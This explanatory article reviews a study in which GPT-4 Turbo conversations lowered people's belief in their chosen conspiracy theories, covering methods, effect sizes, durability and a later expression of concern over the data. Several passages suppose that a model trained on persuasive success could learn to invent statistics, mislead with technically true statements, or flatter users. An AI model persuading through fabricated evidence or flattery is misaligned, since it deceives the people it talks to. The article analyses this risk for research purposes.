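# How accurate AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and whether persuasion must cost truth

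## Why conspiracy beliefs were thought to resist evidence, and what a tradeoff between persuasion and truth would be

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret plot of powerful and malevolent people. Well-known examples are that the United States government staged the 1969 moon landing and that Lee Harvey Oswald had accomplices in killing John F. Kennedy. *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) reported that over half of Americans thought Oswald did not act alone and over a third thought global warming was a hoax. A conspiracy theory can be true. The CIA, for example, secretly ran mind-control experiments under Project MK Ultra.

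Psychologists long treated belief in conspiracy theories as a standard case of resistance to evidence. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand challenged that view in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They originally reported that a short conversation with an AI model reduced participants' belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about a fifth. The journal *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper's data and screening, which Phelan summarised in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The finding bears on the old question of whether facts can move people who believe in conspiracies. It also raises the newer question of whether an AI model that can persuade this well while telling the truth could persuade even better by lying.

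### Needs, motives and self-sealing theories

The dominant account before 2024 explained conspiracy beliefs by what they do for the people who hold them. Douglas and colleagues sort the motives into epistemic (wanting to understand events and feel certain about them), existential (wanting to feel safe and in control) and social (wanting to think well of oneself and one's group). Other psychologists added the wish to feel unique. In some experiments consistent with this account, people endorsed conspiracy theories more when researchers made them feel unable to control outcomes, and less when researchers affirmed their sense of control. In *Belief in conspiracy theories*, Van Prooijen and Douglas (2018) stated the view strongly, writing that negative emotions "and not rational deliberations" cause conspiracy beliefs.

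Suppose someone loses a job when a factory closes and comes to believe that a hidden group of bankers planned the closure. The theory meets a need to explain the loss by giving it a cause and a culprit. Dropping the theory would leave this person without that explanation, even if the evidence were against it, so they have a reason to look for faults in unwelcome facts and accept welcome ones without scrutiny. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) describes as reasoning that follows personal or moral values more than objective evidence.

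Conspiracy theories also give believers a way to dismiss objections. If the plotters are good at hiding what they did, a believer should expect a lack of evidence, and anyone who argues against the theory may be part of the plot.

Memory adds an obstacle that has little to do with motives. In a typical experiment that Ecker and colleagues describe, participants read that arson probably caused a fire and later read that it did not. Many still rely on the arson story when answering questions about the fire, even though they can recall the correction. Researchers call this the continued influence effect. Ecker and colleagues cite it, along with the evidence on motives, against the "information deficit model", the assumption that people hold false beliefs because they lack facts and will drop those beliefs once they have them.

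Conspiracy beliefs are also stable. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* cites seven monthly surveys in which belief scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, meaning that roughly nine tenths of the variation was between people and only about a tenth was within the same person from month to month.

This evidence supports a weaker conclusion than many psychologists drew from it. Stable scores show that people seldom change their minds in ordinary life, where few meet a good argument against their own theory. The evidence on needs is also uneven. *Constructing unverifiable reality* cites studies that found no significant link between conspiracy belief and anxiety, uncertainty or lack of control. Douglas and colleagues had already noted that conspiracy theories may be "more appealing than satisfying", since reading them tended to lower people's sense of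 control, although the participants in those experiments were mostly students and survey panelists who did not already believe the theories. A need may explain why someone took up a belief, but only experiments with actual corrections can tell us how much contrary evidence it would take to change that belief.

### The record of earlier corrections

Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, ran one of the more direct tests. They played Hungarian adults a recording of about four and a half minutes in which a speaker claimed that bankers, Jews and the European Union were secretly exploiting Hungary. Participants rated their agreement and then heard one of four further recordings: a point-by-point rebuttal with numbers, a speech that mocked believers, a speech that asked for empathy with the accused groups, or a weather forecast.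 The rebuttal and the mockery lowered belief, but the appeal to empathy did not. Rational argument therefore had some effect. However, everyone in that group heard the same rebuttal, and it answered a speech they had just listened to, which may not have included their own reasons for believing.

The force was also slight. O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, reviewed 13 articles with 48 comparisons between groups or time points. They used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Factual counterarguments, including the Hungarian ones, came out between 0.13 and 0.29, which is small. Two approaches did far better:

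- "Inoculation", in which people hear a weakened version of a conspiracy theory and its refutation before they meet the real thing, reached 1.3 in its best case. The effect largely vanished when researchers warned participants about it beforehand, and it is of no use for someone who already believes.
- A three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience reached 1.07. Few believers will enrol in one.

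The figure that the 2024 paper cites for this whole literature comes from a larger meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Stasielowicz, in *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, combined 273 effect sizes from 56 samples and 27,996 people and found an average of *g* = 0.16, with a 95 per cent credible range from 0.12 to 0.20. Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* with a small adjustment that keeps it from running too high in small samples:

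*g* ≈ (average belief in the control group − average belief in the treated group) ÷ standard deviation of belief

An effect of 0.16 means that the treated group ended up about a sixth of a standard deviation less convinced than the control group. In the first experiment of the 2024 paper, participants' average belief in fifteen well-known conspiracy theories had a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (original figure), so 0.16 comes to about 3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person has a weaker belief than about 56 per cent of the control group. With no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent.

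Because *g* divides the change in belief by the spread of scores, the same movement in points yields a larger *g* in a group whose members hold similar views, which makes values from very different samples hard to compare. Stasielowicz rated 82 per cent of the available studies as being at high risk of bias, though the risk scores did not predict how well an intervention worked. Hardly any studies followed people over time. Costello and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work tested arguments on randomly chosen survey workers, many of whom would never have held the theory in question. The figure of 0.16 is a fair summary of what researchers had tried, but it doesn't show how much the best possible argument could change a convinced believer's mind.

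### The rival hypothesis

Costello and colleagues proposed that earlier corrections had been too general. Conspiracy believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong or misread, and can out-argue a sceptic who has not studied the details. Two people may also believe the same theory for different reasons. One may think the American government carried out the September 11 attacks because they have read that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel, and another because a third tower fell without being hit by a plane. A pamphlet explaining why such a large plot could never have stayed secret does not address either reason, so both people can read it without changing their minds.

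Older research hinted at this. Stasielowicz estimated that interventions which checked specific claims, fitted their content to specific beliefs and measured belief with more than one question could exceed *g* = 0.3, about twice the average. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports that the published version found larger effects when the arguments addressed the same belief that the questionnaire measured. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of corrections to misinformation in general, found much larger effects, with *d* between 1.14 and 1.33, but they shrank when people had come up with their own reasons to support the misinformation. If people's own reasons protect the belief, a correction has to address those reasons.

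If a conspiracy belief persists because it meets psychological needs, a better argument should do little to change it, especially among people to whom the theory matters most. If it persists because earlier rebuttals were too general, a reply to a person's own evidence should lower belief even among those people. Nobody could test this at scale when a well-informed person had to write each reply, but a language model can write replies for thousands of people.

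A fall in belief would not by itself show what caused it. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that offered no facts. It asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and what reservations they had, and their belief weakened afterwards. Belief also weakened among people who reflected on their reservations without a chatbot. Reflection weakened ordinary beliefs about as much, such as the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Talking or thinking about a belief may therefore weaken it a little, regardless of the evidence.

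### Language models and what training rewards

The 2024 experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, which is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, based on patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. A chat model is a language model that its developer has adapted for conversation. Before the conversation starts, it receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that the other person does not see. Costello and colleagues used the system prompt to instruct the model to argue against the participant's theory, and included the participant's stated reasons for believing it. A different system prompt can make the same model argue for the theory.

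Developers can also change the model through post-training, which is further training of a finished language model to alter how it behaves. In one common form, the developer has the model write many answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Only the score guides the adjustment. Suppose the score is how far a conversation moved the listener's belief. An invented statistic then gets the same score as a real one that moves the listener equally far. If invented statistics convince better on average, training will make them more common, even though nobody told the model to lie.

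The finding about conspiracy theories interests people who study AI because a model rewarded for convincing people may learn to convince them rather than to be right, and the people it convinces will have trouble noticing. Rand told The Wall Street Journal, in *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), that commercial models are also meant to produce responses that users like, and that it is unclear how far they will correct users instead of flattering them. The 2024 paper acknowledges that made-up claims might allow more compelling arguments, so models with looser restrictions could be more persuasive than GPT-4.

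### The cost of accuracy

Making that worry precise takes two quantities. The persuasive effect, *P*, is the average movement of belief in the intended direction, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group or with belief before the conversation. Claim-level accuracy, *A*, is how true the individual factual statements in the conversation are, as rated by a person or by another model; let it also run from 0 to 100. Every set-up, meaning a particular model with a particular system prompt and particular post-training, has its own *P* and its own *A*. Choose a minimum level of accuracy, *a*. The cost of accuracy at that level is

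*C*(*a*) = largest *P* of any available set-up − largest *P* of any set-up with *A* ≥ *a*

A persuasiveness-accuracy tradeoff exists at level *a* when *C*(*a*) is greater than zero. *C*(*a*) is never negative, because the best set-up left after ruling some out cannot be more persuasive than the best overall. Raising *a* never lowers *C*(*a*). *C*(*a*) is zero exactly when at least one of the most persuasive set-ups meets the accuracy standard.

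Take four set-ups with invented numbers:

| Set-up | Persuasive effect *P* | Claim-level accuracy *A* |
|---|---|---|
| K | 12 | 95 |
| L | 9 | 98 |
| M | 17 | 60 |
| N | 4 | 40 |

With a minimum accuracy of 90, the best permitted set-up is K and the best overall is M, so the requirement reduces persuasion by 17 − 12 = 5 points. With a minimum of 97, only L qualifies, and the reduction grows to 8 points. A team that has tested only K can truthfully report that a model with almost entirely accurate claims moved people 12 points, but not that requiring accuracy left persuasion undiminished. If M had scored 11 instead of 17, the reduction at 90 would be zero, and the team's data from K would be the same. One accurate and persuasive model shows that accuracy and persuasion can go together, but finding out whether requiring accuracy reduces persuasion also means building and testing an inaccurate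 competitor.

Set-up N is both inaccurate and unpersuasive. A researcher who tested many set-ups like it would find that more accurate models tend to be more persuasive, and could make the opposite mistake of concluding that there is no tradeoff. Requiring an accuracy of 90 would still lower the maximum persuasion by 5 points, because that loss depends only on the most persuasive set-ups. Real experiments cover only a few set-ups, so they can underestimate the loss if an untested inaccurate set-up would be more persuasive than M, or overestimate it if an untested accurate one would be more persuasive than K.

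A conversation can score close to 100 on *A* even if it is full of paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A high minimum on *A* therefore rules out false claims but does not guarantee that the listener ends up with a truer belief.

The amount of persuasion lost by requiring accuracy may also depend on the target belief, the position that the system prompt tells the model to argue for. A ban on false claims takes little away from the case for a true belief, because accurate evidence for it is usually plentiful, but it may remove most of the case for a false one, because the accurate material that supports it is thin and selective. The loss should therefore be measured separately for true and false targets. Suppose that an unrestricted model moves people 13 points towards either kind of target, and that a minimum accuracy of 90 reduces this to 12 points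 for true targets and 4 for false ones. The losses are then 1 and 9 points. In this invented example, the unrestricted model is equally persuasive for true and false targets, but requiring accuracy barely reduces its persuasiveness for true ones.

Whether unrestricted persuasion favours the truth is thus a separate question from whether requiring accuracy makes persuasion less effective, and evidence on one does not settle the other. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied whether the persuasive power of language models favours accurate claims over false ones. It might, because strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, and true claims should be easier to argue for well. But a language model can produce specious or invented arguments on request, and a listener without time to check them may not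 be able to tell them from sound ones.

Arguing against a conspiracy theory usually means arguing for a true conclusion, but a model told to talk someone out of believing in MK Ultra, a real CIA program, is arguing for a false one.

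## How the conversation was run, step by step

Participants could name any conspiracy theory, so GPT-4 Turbo had to argue against whichever one they chose. Costello and colleagues recruited American adults who take online surveys for money. They ran the procedure in January 2024 (Study 1) and again, with small changes, in February and March (Study 2). A session took roughly half an hour, of which the conversation with the model averaged 8.4 minutes (original figure).

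### Stating the belief

Participants first wrote a few sentences about why they were taking the survey. GPT-4 Turbo scored the coherence of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers turned away people who had low scores. They needed this screening because the method depends on people who can and will write about what they think, and it also helped catch automated survey-takers.

In Study 1, participants then rated fifteen well-known conspiracy theories. Study 2 dropped this list, in case reading it had made people more likely to report a conspiracy belief. It also blocked pasting, so that participants couldn't paste in answers from their own chatbots.

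The main question in Study 1 was "What is a significant conspiracy theory that you find credible and compelling?" On the next page, participants described what evidence or events had first led them to believe the theory, and how they reconciled that evidence with the accepted explanation. The wording in Study 2 was gentler. Participants read a description of theories about secret plans, which mentioned that "some people" call them conspiracy theories, and then said whether they found any of them credible.

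Open questions let the researchers test theories they would not have thought to list. The questions also gave the model the participant's own reasons, so it could respond to them.

GPT-4 Turbo then condensed each answer into one sentence. The researchers instructed it to write an assertion that the participant would agree with, to leave out the supporting evidence, and to avoid judging the belief or calling it a conspiracy theory. Participants rated this sentence on a scale from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). They also checked whether it summarised their answer accurately, as Walsh describes in *MIT study*. In Study 2, 90.6 per cent said it did (original figure).

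The researchers planned to analyse only people who had described a conspiracy theory, accepted the summary and rated it at least 50. They used GPT-4 Turbo to classify which descriptions counted as conspiracy theories. All of these criteria use answers from before the conversation. Excluding people based on how they responded to the model could have created an apparent effect where none existed.

The paper's correction partly concerns this screening. According to Phelan, the manuscript and the published analysis code applied the criteria inconsistently, and an error in merging files added stray rows to the public data. The original article reported 2,190 believers. The researchers corrected the paper's data archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in September 2026. The corrected archive has 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2, and 2,044 of them rated their belief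 both before and after the conversation.

### The control group

The researchers randomly assigned 60 per cent of participants to a debunking conversation and 40 per cent to a conversation about something else. The uneven split costs little. The uncertainty in a difference between two group averages is proportional to

√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 1,000 people, moving from 500 and 500 to 600 and 400 raises this by about 2 per cent, and the researchers get 100 more debunking conversations to study.

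Each person in the control group also had a three-round conversation, on one of three topics. For two of the topics, the American medical system and firefighters, the model asked open-ended questions about the participant's experience. For the third, it debated whether cats or dogs are better, and the researchers told it to look for points of disagreement. They also told it to avoid conspiracy theories, politics and religion in all three conversations. The three groups did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them.

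Everyone in the control group described a conspiracy theory, explained their reasons and rated the model's summary, then chatted with the same AI and rated the summary again. If any of these steps weakened belief, it should have done so in both groups. The cats-and-dogs debate also controls for the possibility that arguing with any articulate AI makes people less sure of themselves.

A control group was also necessary because people don't give exactly the same rating every time. Someone who usually answers 47 might answer 55 on the day, enter the analysis, and drift back to 47 afterwards. Someone who usually answers 53 but answers 45 that day would be excluded, so their return to 53 wouldn't be counted. Average belief would therefore fall slightly even if the model had persuaded nobody. If belief drops from 80 to 68 after debunking conversations and from 80 to 78 after control conversations,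 the persuasive effect is 12 − 2 = 10 points. Costello and colleagues made this comparison with a regression that also adjusted for each person's first rating.

Because only the treated group spent eight minutes discussing their theory, comparing them with the control group cannot separate the effect of the model's evidence from the effect of thinking harder about the belief. The "street epistemologist" experiments suggest that reflection alone can have some effect. *Just the facts* later tested eight altered versions of the conversation to find out which parts mattered.

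Participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI, which the researchers disclosed to avoid deceiving anyone. The researchers did not expect the disclosure to help, because earlier studies had mostly found that people are less receptive to corrections and advice labeled as coming from an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* later reported that the method also works when participants think the AI is a human. Participants did not know beforehand that the model would try to change their minds.

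### What the model received

For a debunking conversation, the system prompt first gave the model the goal "to very effectively persuade" users to stop believing the theory, then the one-sentence summary, the participant's rating and an explanation of the scale. The participant's written reasons came next, presented as the first message in the chat, so the model's opening reply could address the evidence immediately. The researchers asked the model to show users, "based on their own reasoning", that the theory was unsupported, to let them reflect on their beliefs, and to use simple language.

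In the prompt, the researchers asked the model to be persuasive but left the method open. They did not tell it to be accurate, cite sources or even use evidence.

Study 1 used the GPT-4 Turbo version gpt-4-1106-preview, and Study 2 used the newer gpt-4-0125-preview. Neither could search the web, so both relied on their training and what the participant wrote. The researchers set no limit on the length of replies, which often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. Participants saw a loading screen until each reply was complete. The models did not retain earlier messages between replies, so the survey software resent them each time.

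The public version of the chatbot, DebunkBot, now runs on Google's Gemini, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. Anyone who tries it today is therefore using a different model from the one in the experiments.

After the third round, participants rated the same one-sentence summary again. People in Study 1 also repeated their ratings of the fifteen well-known theories, and the researchers contacted them again after ten days and after two months.

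### Aliens at a Miami mall

The researchers put the conversations online, where visitors can sort them by how much the participant's belief changed. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprints one with a participant who believed that aliens had recently appeared at a mall in Miami. The participant had seen a video of what looked like an alien, and could not see why every police officer in Miami would turn up for what news reports had described as an unarmed fight among juveniles.

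GPT-4 Turbo's summary said that aliens had been at the mall and that the media had misconstrued the event as a juvenile altercation, despite the police response and the video. The summary included some of the evidence, although the researchers had asked for only the assertion. The participant rated the summary 78.

In its first reply, the model said it was reasonable to wonder about the size of the police response, but that police often send many officers to a crowded place in case trouble escalates. It said the video might show a costume, a shadow or a reflection, or that someone might have altered it. It also made a point the participant had not raised, that a real alien encounter would probably have drawn attention from scientists and the rest of the world. It said this did "not completely disprove the theory" and asked what the participant thought.

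The participant was not yet convinced. They said that the media might be hiding something, and that a photograph showed police surrounding a figure even though nobody was arrested. They also asked why the place was so brightly lit.

In its second reply, the model answered these points in turn. It said that police use bright lights to see what they are doing and to keep people safe, and that officers may have briefly detained the figure in the photograph and then let them go. It added that the first reports may have made the incident sound worse than it was, and that officers nearby may have joined in. The model granted that the media do not always disclose everything at once, but disputed that this pointed to a cover-up of aliens. It also cited Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is often the most likely, to argue that an exaggerated fight was a simpler explanation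 than a secret alien visit.

The participant then agreed that it was probably "just an overblown altercation". The third reply praised the participant's curiosity and recommended balancing openness with scepticism, but added no evidence. The participant wrote back that they were amazed the model had changed their mind, and rated the summary 12.

A fall of 66 points is far above the average, so this conversation is an example of how the method can work, not of its usual effect. The model had no police report, witness statement or analysis of the video, and nearly everything it offered was a possible explanation rather than evidence. Its replies never challenged the claims that every officer in Miami had come and that the police had arrested nobody, which a model with web access could have checked.

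The replies may have worked because the participant's case rested largely on details that seemed to have no ordinary explanation, such as the lights at the Miami mall and the lack of an arrest. Even an unproven explanation weakens that kind of argument if it is plausible. But the explanations had to address those particular details, which a general leaflet about aliens would not have done.

Another participant thought the September 11 attacks were an inside job because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel beams. The chatbot replied that the steel did not need to melt for the towers to fall. In an interview carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Rand explained that steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit. The claim about melting is true, but the participant's argument also depends on the unstated assumption that only melted steel can fail. The model could answer this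 argument with a fact that anyone can look up, whereas in the Miami conversation it could only suggest what might have happened.

### Prompting and training

The researchers got the model to argue this way by giving it instructions. It was a finished commercial model, and they did no fine-tuning or other post-training on it. Some news reports misleadingly suggested otherwise. Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind* described "an AI fine-tuned for debunking", and Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024) wrote of chatbots "trained in the basics of debate".

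A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training. Call them θ. The model draws each reply from a probability distribution,

*p*_θ(reply | system prompt, conversation so far)

which means that θ determines how likely each possible reply is, given the text the model has received. Prompting changes the text to the right of the bar and leaves θ alone. Training a model on persuasive success would change θ itself, to increase the average value of

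belief before the conversation − belief after the conversation

Participants' ratings would feed back into the model as the score that guides its post-training.

The 2024 experiments had no such loop. The model received each participant's first rating, but the second went only into the researchers' data. Within each study, all participants talked to the same model, which did not learn from earlier conversations. The model version changed between the studies because OpenAI, which makes GPT-4 Turbo, updated it.

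Prompting gives fairly loose control over what a model does. In the second part of Study 2, Costello and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory, to see whether the participant would sign it. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a petition for more government transparency about aliens, which a believer would gladly sign. Crowd workers later rated the petitions, and of the 404 with at least two ratings, a majority of raters thought only 199 opposed the theory (original figures). The researchers dropped the measure. The model had written petitions as asked, but many didn't serve their purpose, and it had no feedback to learn from.

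OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo before the researchers used it, and outsiders cannot inspect the model to see how much of its skill at arguing came from that fine-tuning. But the researchers can rule out that their own experiment rewarded the model for changing beliefs.

This makes the 2024 conversations an unusual test of how persuasion relates to truth. The researchers told the model to persuade but did not require accuracy, so it could have invented evidence. But if an invented claim worked on one participant, that could not make the model more likely to use it on the next. Any accuracy in the model's claims came from how OpenAI had built it, and another model, or the same one after training on belief change, might produce quite different arguments from the same prompt.

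## How far beliefs moved, and how long the change lasted

After three rounds of discussing a conspiracy theory they had named themselves (their focal conspiracy) with GPT-4 Turbo, participants were clearly less sure of it. Belief hardly changed in the control group, who talked to the model about firefighters, medicine or pets. Costello and colleagues originally estimated the persuasive effect, the extra fall in belief in the debunking group compared with the control group, at 16.8 points in Study 1 and 12.3 in Study 2. They ran a supplementary experiment through Lucid, which supplies survey-takers who mostly answer non-academic questionnaires and tend to pay less attention.

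| Original figures | Persuasive effect (points) | 95% confidence interval | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 16.8 | 13.8 to 19.7 | 1.15 |
| Study 2 | 12.3 | 10.1 to 14.7 | 0.79 |
| Lucid sample | 11.0 | 5.9 to 16.1 | 0.53 |

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect. All three intervals here lie well above zero.

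The 4.5-point gap between the two main studies is larger than chance alone would usually produce, since its interval runs from about 0.7 to 8.3. Study 2 used a gentler question and a newer version of the model, and it had no opening list of well-known theories. The researchers changed these things together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The average effect across the two studies, with more weight given to the more precise one, is about 14 points.

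Participants rated a sentence that GPT-4 Turbo had written, but the effect does not depend on the model's phrasing. In Study 1, 303 participants had named a theory that closely matched one of the fifteen on the questionnaire, and they rated the questionnaire's wording before and after the conversation. On that fixed wording, belief fell by 12.0 points relative to the control group (interval 7.5 to 16.6, original figures).

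Cohen's *d* exaggerates how much stronger the Study 1 effect was than those of earlier interventions, because the researchers had excluded everyone who started below 50, which narrowed the spread of scores and inflated *d*. The Study 1 value of 1.15 is seven times Stasielowicz's average of 0.16 for earlier interventions, but in points the effect is about five times the 3 or so that 0.16 represents. Differences in spread also affect comparisons with the Lucid sample. Its effect is only about a point smaller than that of Study 2, but its *d* is a third lower because its members' ratings varied more.

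### What "about 20 per cent" means

The best-known figure from the paper is a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent. This is neither the share of people who changed their minds nor a fall of 20 points. It is a relative fall:

(average belief before − average belief after) ÷ average belief before

In Study 1 belief fell by 21.4 per cent in the debunking group and 1.0 per cent in the control group. In Study 2 the falls were 19.4 and 2.9 per cent (original figures). Working backwards from these numbers gives an average belief in the Study 1 debunking group of roughly 82 at the start and roughly 65 at the end. The headline figure is the debunking group's fall, without subtracting the control group's. Subtracting it leaves about 20 per cent in Study 1 and between 16 and 17 per cent in Study 2.

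An average of 65 is still on the believing side of the scale. After the conversation, 27.4 per cent of the debunking group in Study 1 were below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group (original figures). Nearly three quarters of the people who argued with GPT-4 Turbo therefore still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false. The 25-point difference between the groups means that about one additional person fell below the midpoint for every four conversations.

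Crossing the midpoint is also a crude measure of changing one's mind, because it counts a move from 52 to 48 but not one from 100 to 55. Nautilus reported that a quarter of participants came to doubt their theory and another quarter became more tentative about it, which leaves about half who moved little or not at all. The average therefore combines a few large reversals, like that of the participant who believed in aliens at the Miami mall, with many small changes.

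### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026 *Science* published its expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a problem the journal is still investigating. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers had told the journal about the problem the month before. After learning that some published values were hard to reproduce, they had investigated and found the inconsistent screening and the stray rows in the public data.

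The researchers then sent *Science* a corrected analysis that started from the raw data. According to Phelan, they reported that the new results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, but the journal was still evaluating that assessment. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change, but declined to give details during the review.

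The original manuscript contains some numerical inconsistencies. It classes 72.2 per cent of 1,055 people in Study 1 as believers, which is about 762, but gives the number analysed as 774. It also reports a change of 0.63 points after ten days, with an interval from −2.72 to 1.46. The midpoint of that interval is −0.63, so a minus sign is apparently missing. Neither error undermines the main result, but such errors make exact values hard to reproduce.

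The corrected data that Costello and colleagues deposited in September 2026 cover 748 people in Study 1, about 3 per cent fewer than the 774 in the original analysis, and 1,346 in Study 2, about 5 per cent fewer than the original 1,416.

The notes to the deposit also clarify how the researchers calculated their intervals. The manuscript had described robust standard errors, which allow for ratings that are more scattered in one group than in another, but the correction keeps the original code's method, which assumes equal scatter. This choice can make the intervals wider or narrower but does not change the estimated effects.

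The abstract with the corrected data still reports a reduction of about 20 per cent, lasting two months. A companion package on Zenodo, a public repository, contains the full corrected results, a list of the changes and replacement supplementary materials. As of October 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published an erratum or closed its evaluation.

By a rough calculation, the effect in Study 1 would still be about 12 points with the smaller sample, even in an extreme case. In that case, all 26 people who dropped out of the analysis came from the debunking group, which had about 464 members, and every one of them had gone from complete certainty to complete disbelief. The real change is very unlikely to have been so lopsided. But the calculation assumes that the correction only removed people, so it does not account for wrong values in the remaining rows.

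### Ten days and two months later

Only Study 1 had follow-ups. The researchers found no significant change in belief between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. The estimated change after two months was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31 (original figures). Belief had initially dropped by about 17 points, and this interval allows for a rebound of only about 2.

A follow-up can mislead if the people who return to their old beliefs are also the ones who drop out. In Study 1, 14 per cent of participants did not complete the follow-up, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that everyone missing had returned to their exact starting belief. The effect fell to 12.7 points, with an interval from 9.5 to 15.9 (original figures).

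To see how this works, take 100 people whose belief dropped by 17 points each, and suppose that 14 of them disappear. If those 14 count as having relapsed completely, the average drop is

(86 × 17 + 14 × 0) ÷ 100 = 14.6 points

Dropout could have made the lasting effect look somewhat larger than it was, but it cannot have created the effect. Even if the 14 missing people ended up more convinced than when they started, they could not have cancelled the average drop, because each would have had to rise more than 100 points above their starting belief, which is impossible on the scale.

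Costello and colleagues take the persistence as a sign that participants thought the arguments through. They rely on a psychological theory in which people can be persuaded by a "central route", where they weigh the arguments, or a "peripheral route", where they respond to emotion or to features of the speaker. Beliefs changed by the central route are supposed to stay changed longer. The result fits that theory, although the researchers did not observe how participants were thinking.

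The researchers found the initial drop in belief in three samples, but there is less evidence that it lasted. Costello said in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) that more experiments were needed to replicate the lasting effect.

### Other theories and intended behaviour

The conversations also weakened belief in theories the model had not been asked to discuss. Across the fifteen well-known theories in Study 1, excluding each person's own theory, average belief fell by 3.05 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.64 in the control group. After two months, the debunking group's average was still 2.46 points below its starting level (original figures).

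Those averages include many theories that participants had never believed. Among theories that participants had rated above the midpoint, belief fell by 9.39 points in the debunking group and 3.32 in the control group, a difference of about 6 points. Two months later the difference was 5.34, with an interval from 2.29 to 8.40 (original figures). Belief probably fell in the control group because ratings selected for being high tend to be lower when measured again.

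A drop in unrelated conspiracy beliefs could mean that people learned something general, such as that suspicious-looking coincidences often have dull explanations. It could also mean that they realised what answer the researchers hoped for.

In Study 2, the researchers asked participants what they intended to do. After a debunking conversation, people were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their focal conspiracy, by 0.39 standard deviations (interval 0.27 to 0.50). Willingness to ignore or argue with believers in person rose by 0.42 (0.31 to 0.54). Interest in joining a protest in support of the theory fell by 0.12, but the interval of −0.27 to 0.03 includes zero. Few participants had planned to protest before the conversation, which left little room for a decline. These are all original figures. The corrected analysis uses the protest question from only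 the second of Study 2's two survey waves.

These are moderate shifts in what people said they would do. The researchers did not check whether anyone unfollowed an account.

### Who changed less

The effect was smaller for participants who had rated the theory as more important to their beliefs or their understanding of the world. Among those who gave the highest rating, the effect was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4 (original figures). This is significant, as the researchers say, but the interval includes effects close to zero.

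A separate analysis gave a more favourable result using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for combinations of characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects. For people who called their theory extremely important, it estimated that belief fell by between 4.5 and 17.7 points, with a median of 9.7 (original figures). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Both methods suggest that belief fell among the most committed people, but by less than among others.

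When the researchers tested many characteristics together, including politics, education and religiosity, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently predicted larger effects. The conversations still reduced belief among people with minimal trust in AI, but by less, with an estimated median fall of 9.8 points in the causal forest analysis (original figure).

Believing in many conspiracy theories was less of an obstacle. Participants in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who endorsed nearly all fifteen theories on the list, still showed an effect of 9.1 points (interval 2.7 to 15.4, original figures).

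The subject of the theory made no significant difference overall. The researchers sorted the theories into twelve common types and found a significant effect for all but one. Belief fell by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 for those about COVID-19 (original figures). However, some types had few believers, so the researchers could have missed moderate differences between types.

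Daniel Toribio-Florez, a psychologist at the University of Kent, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024) that the average hides this variation. He noted that the effect does not exceed 10 per cent among the more committed and less trusting participants. Someone who goes from 95 to 85 has begun to doubt but still believes the theory. He therefore expected the method to work less well in radicalised groups. The 2024 data support him, and may even overstate the method's effect, because people in such groups are probably rare among those who answer online surveys.

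### Paid survey-takers

Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were mostly Americans who take surveys for money, and that people active in conspiracy groups might respond differently. The share of believers in Study 1 was higher than earlier estimates for the American public, which suggests that some participants named a theory mainly because the survey asked for one. Study 2 dropped the opening list and softened the question, which lowered the share from 72.2 to 64.6 per cent (original figures).

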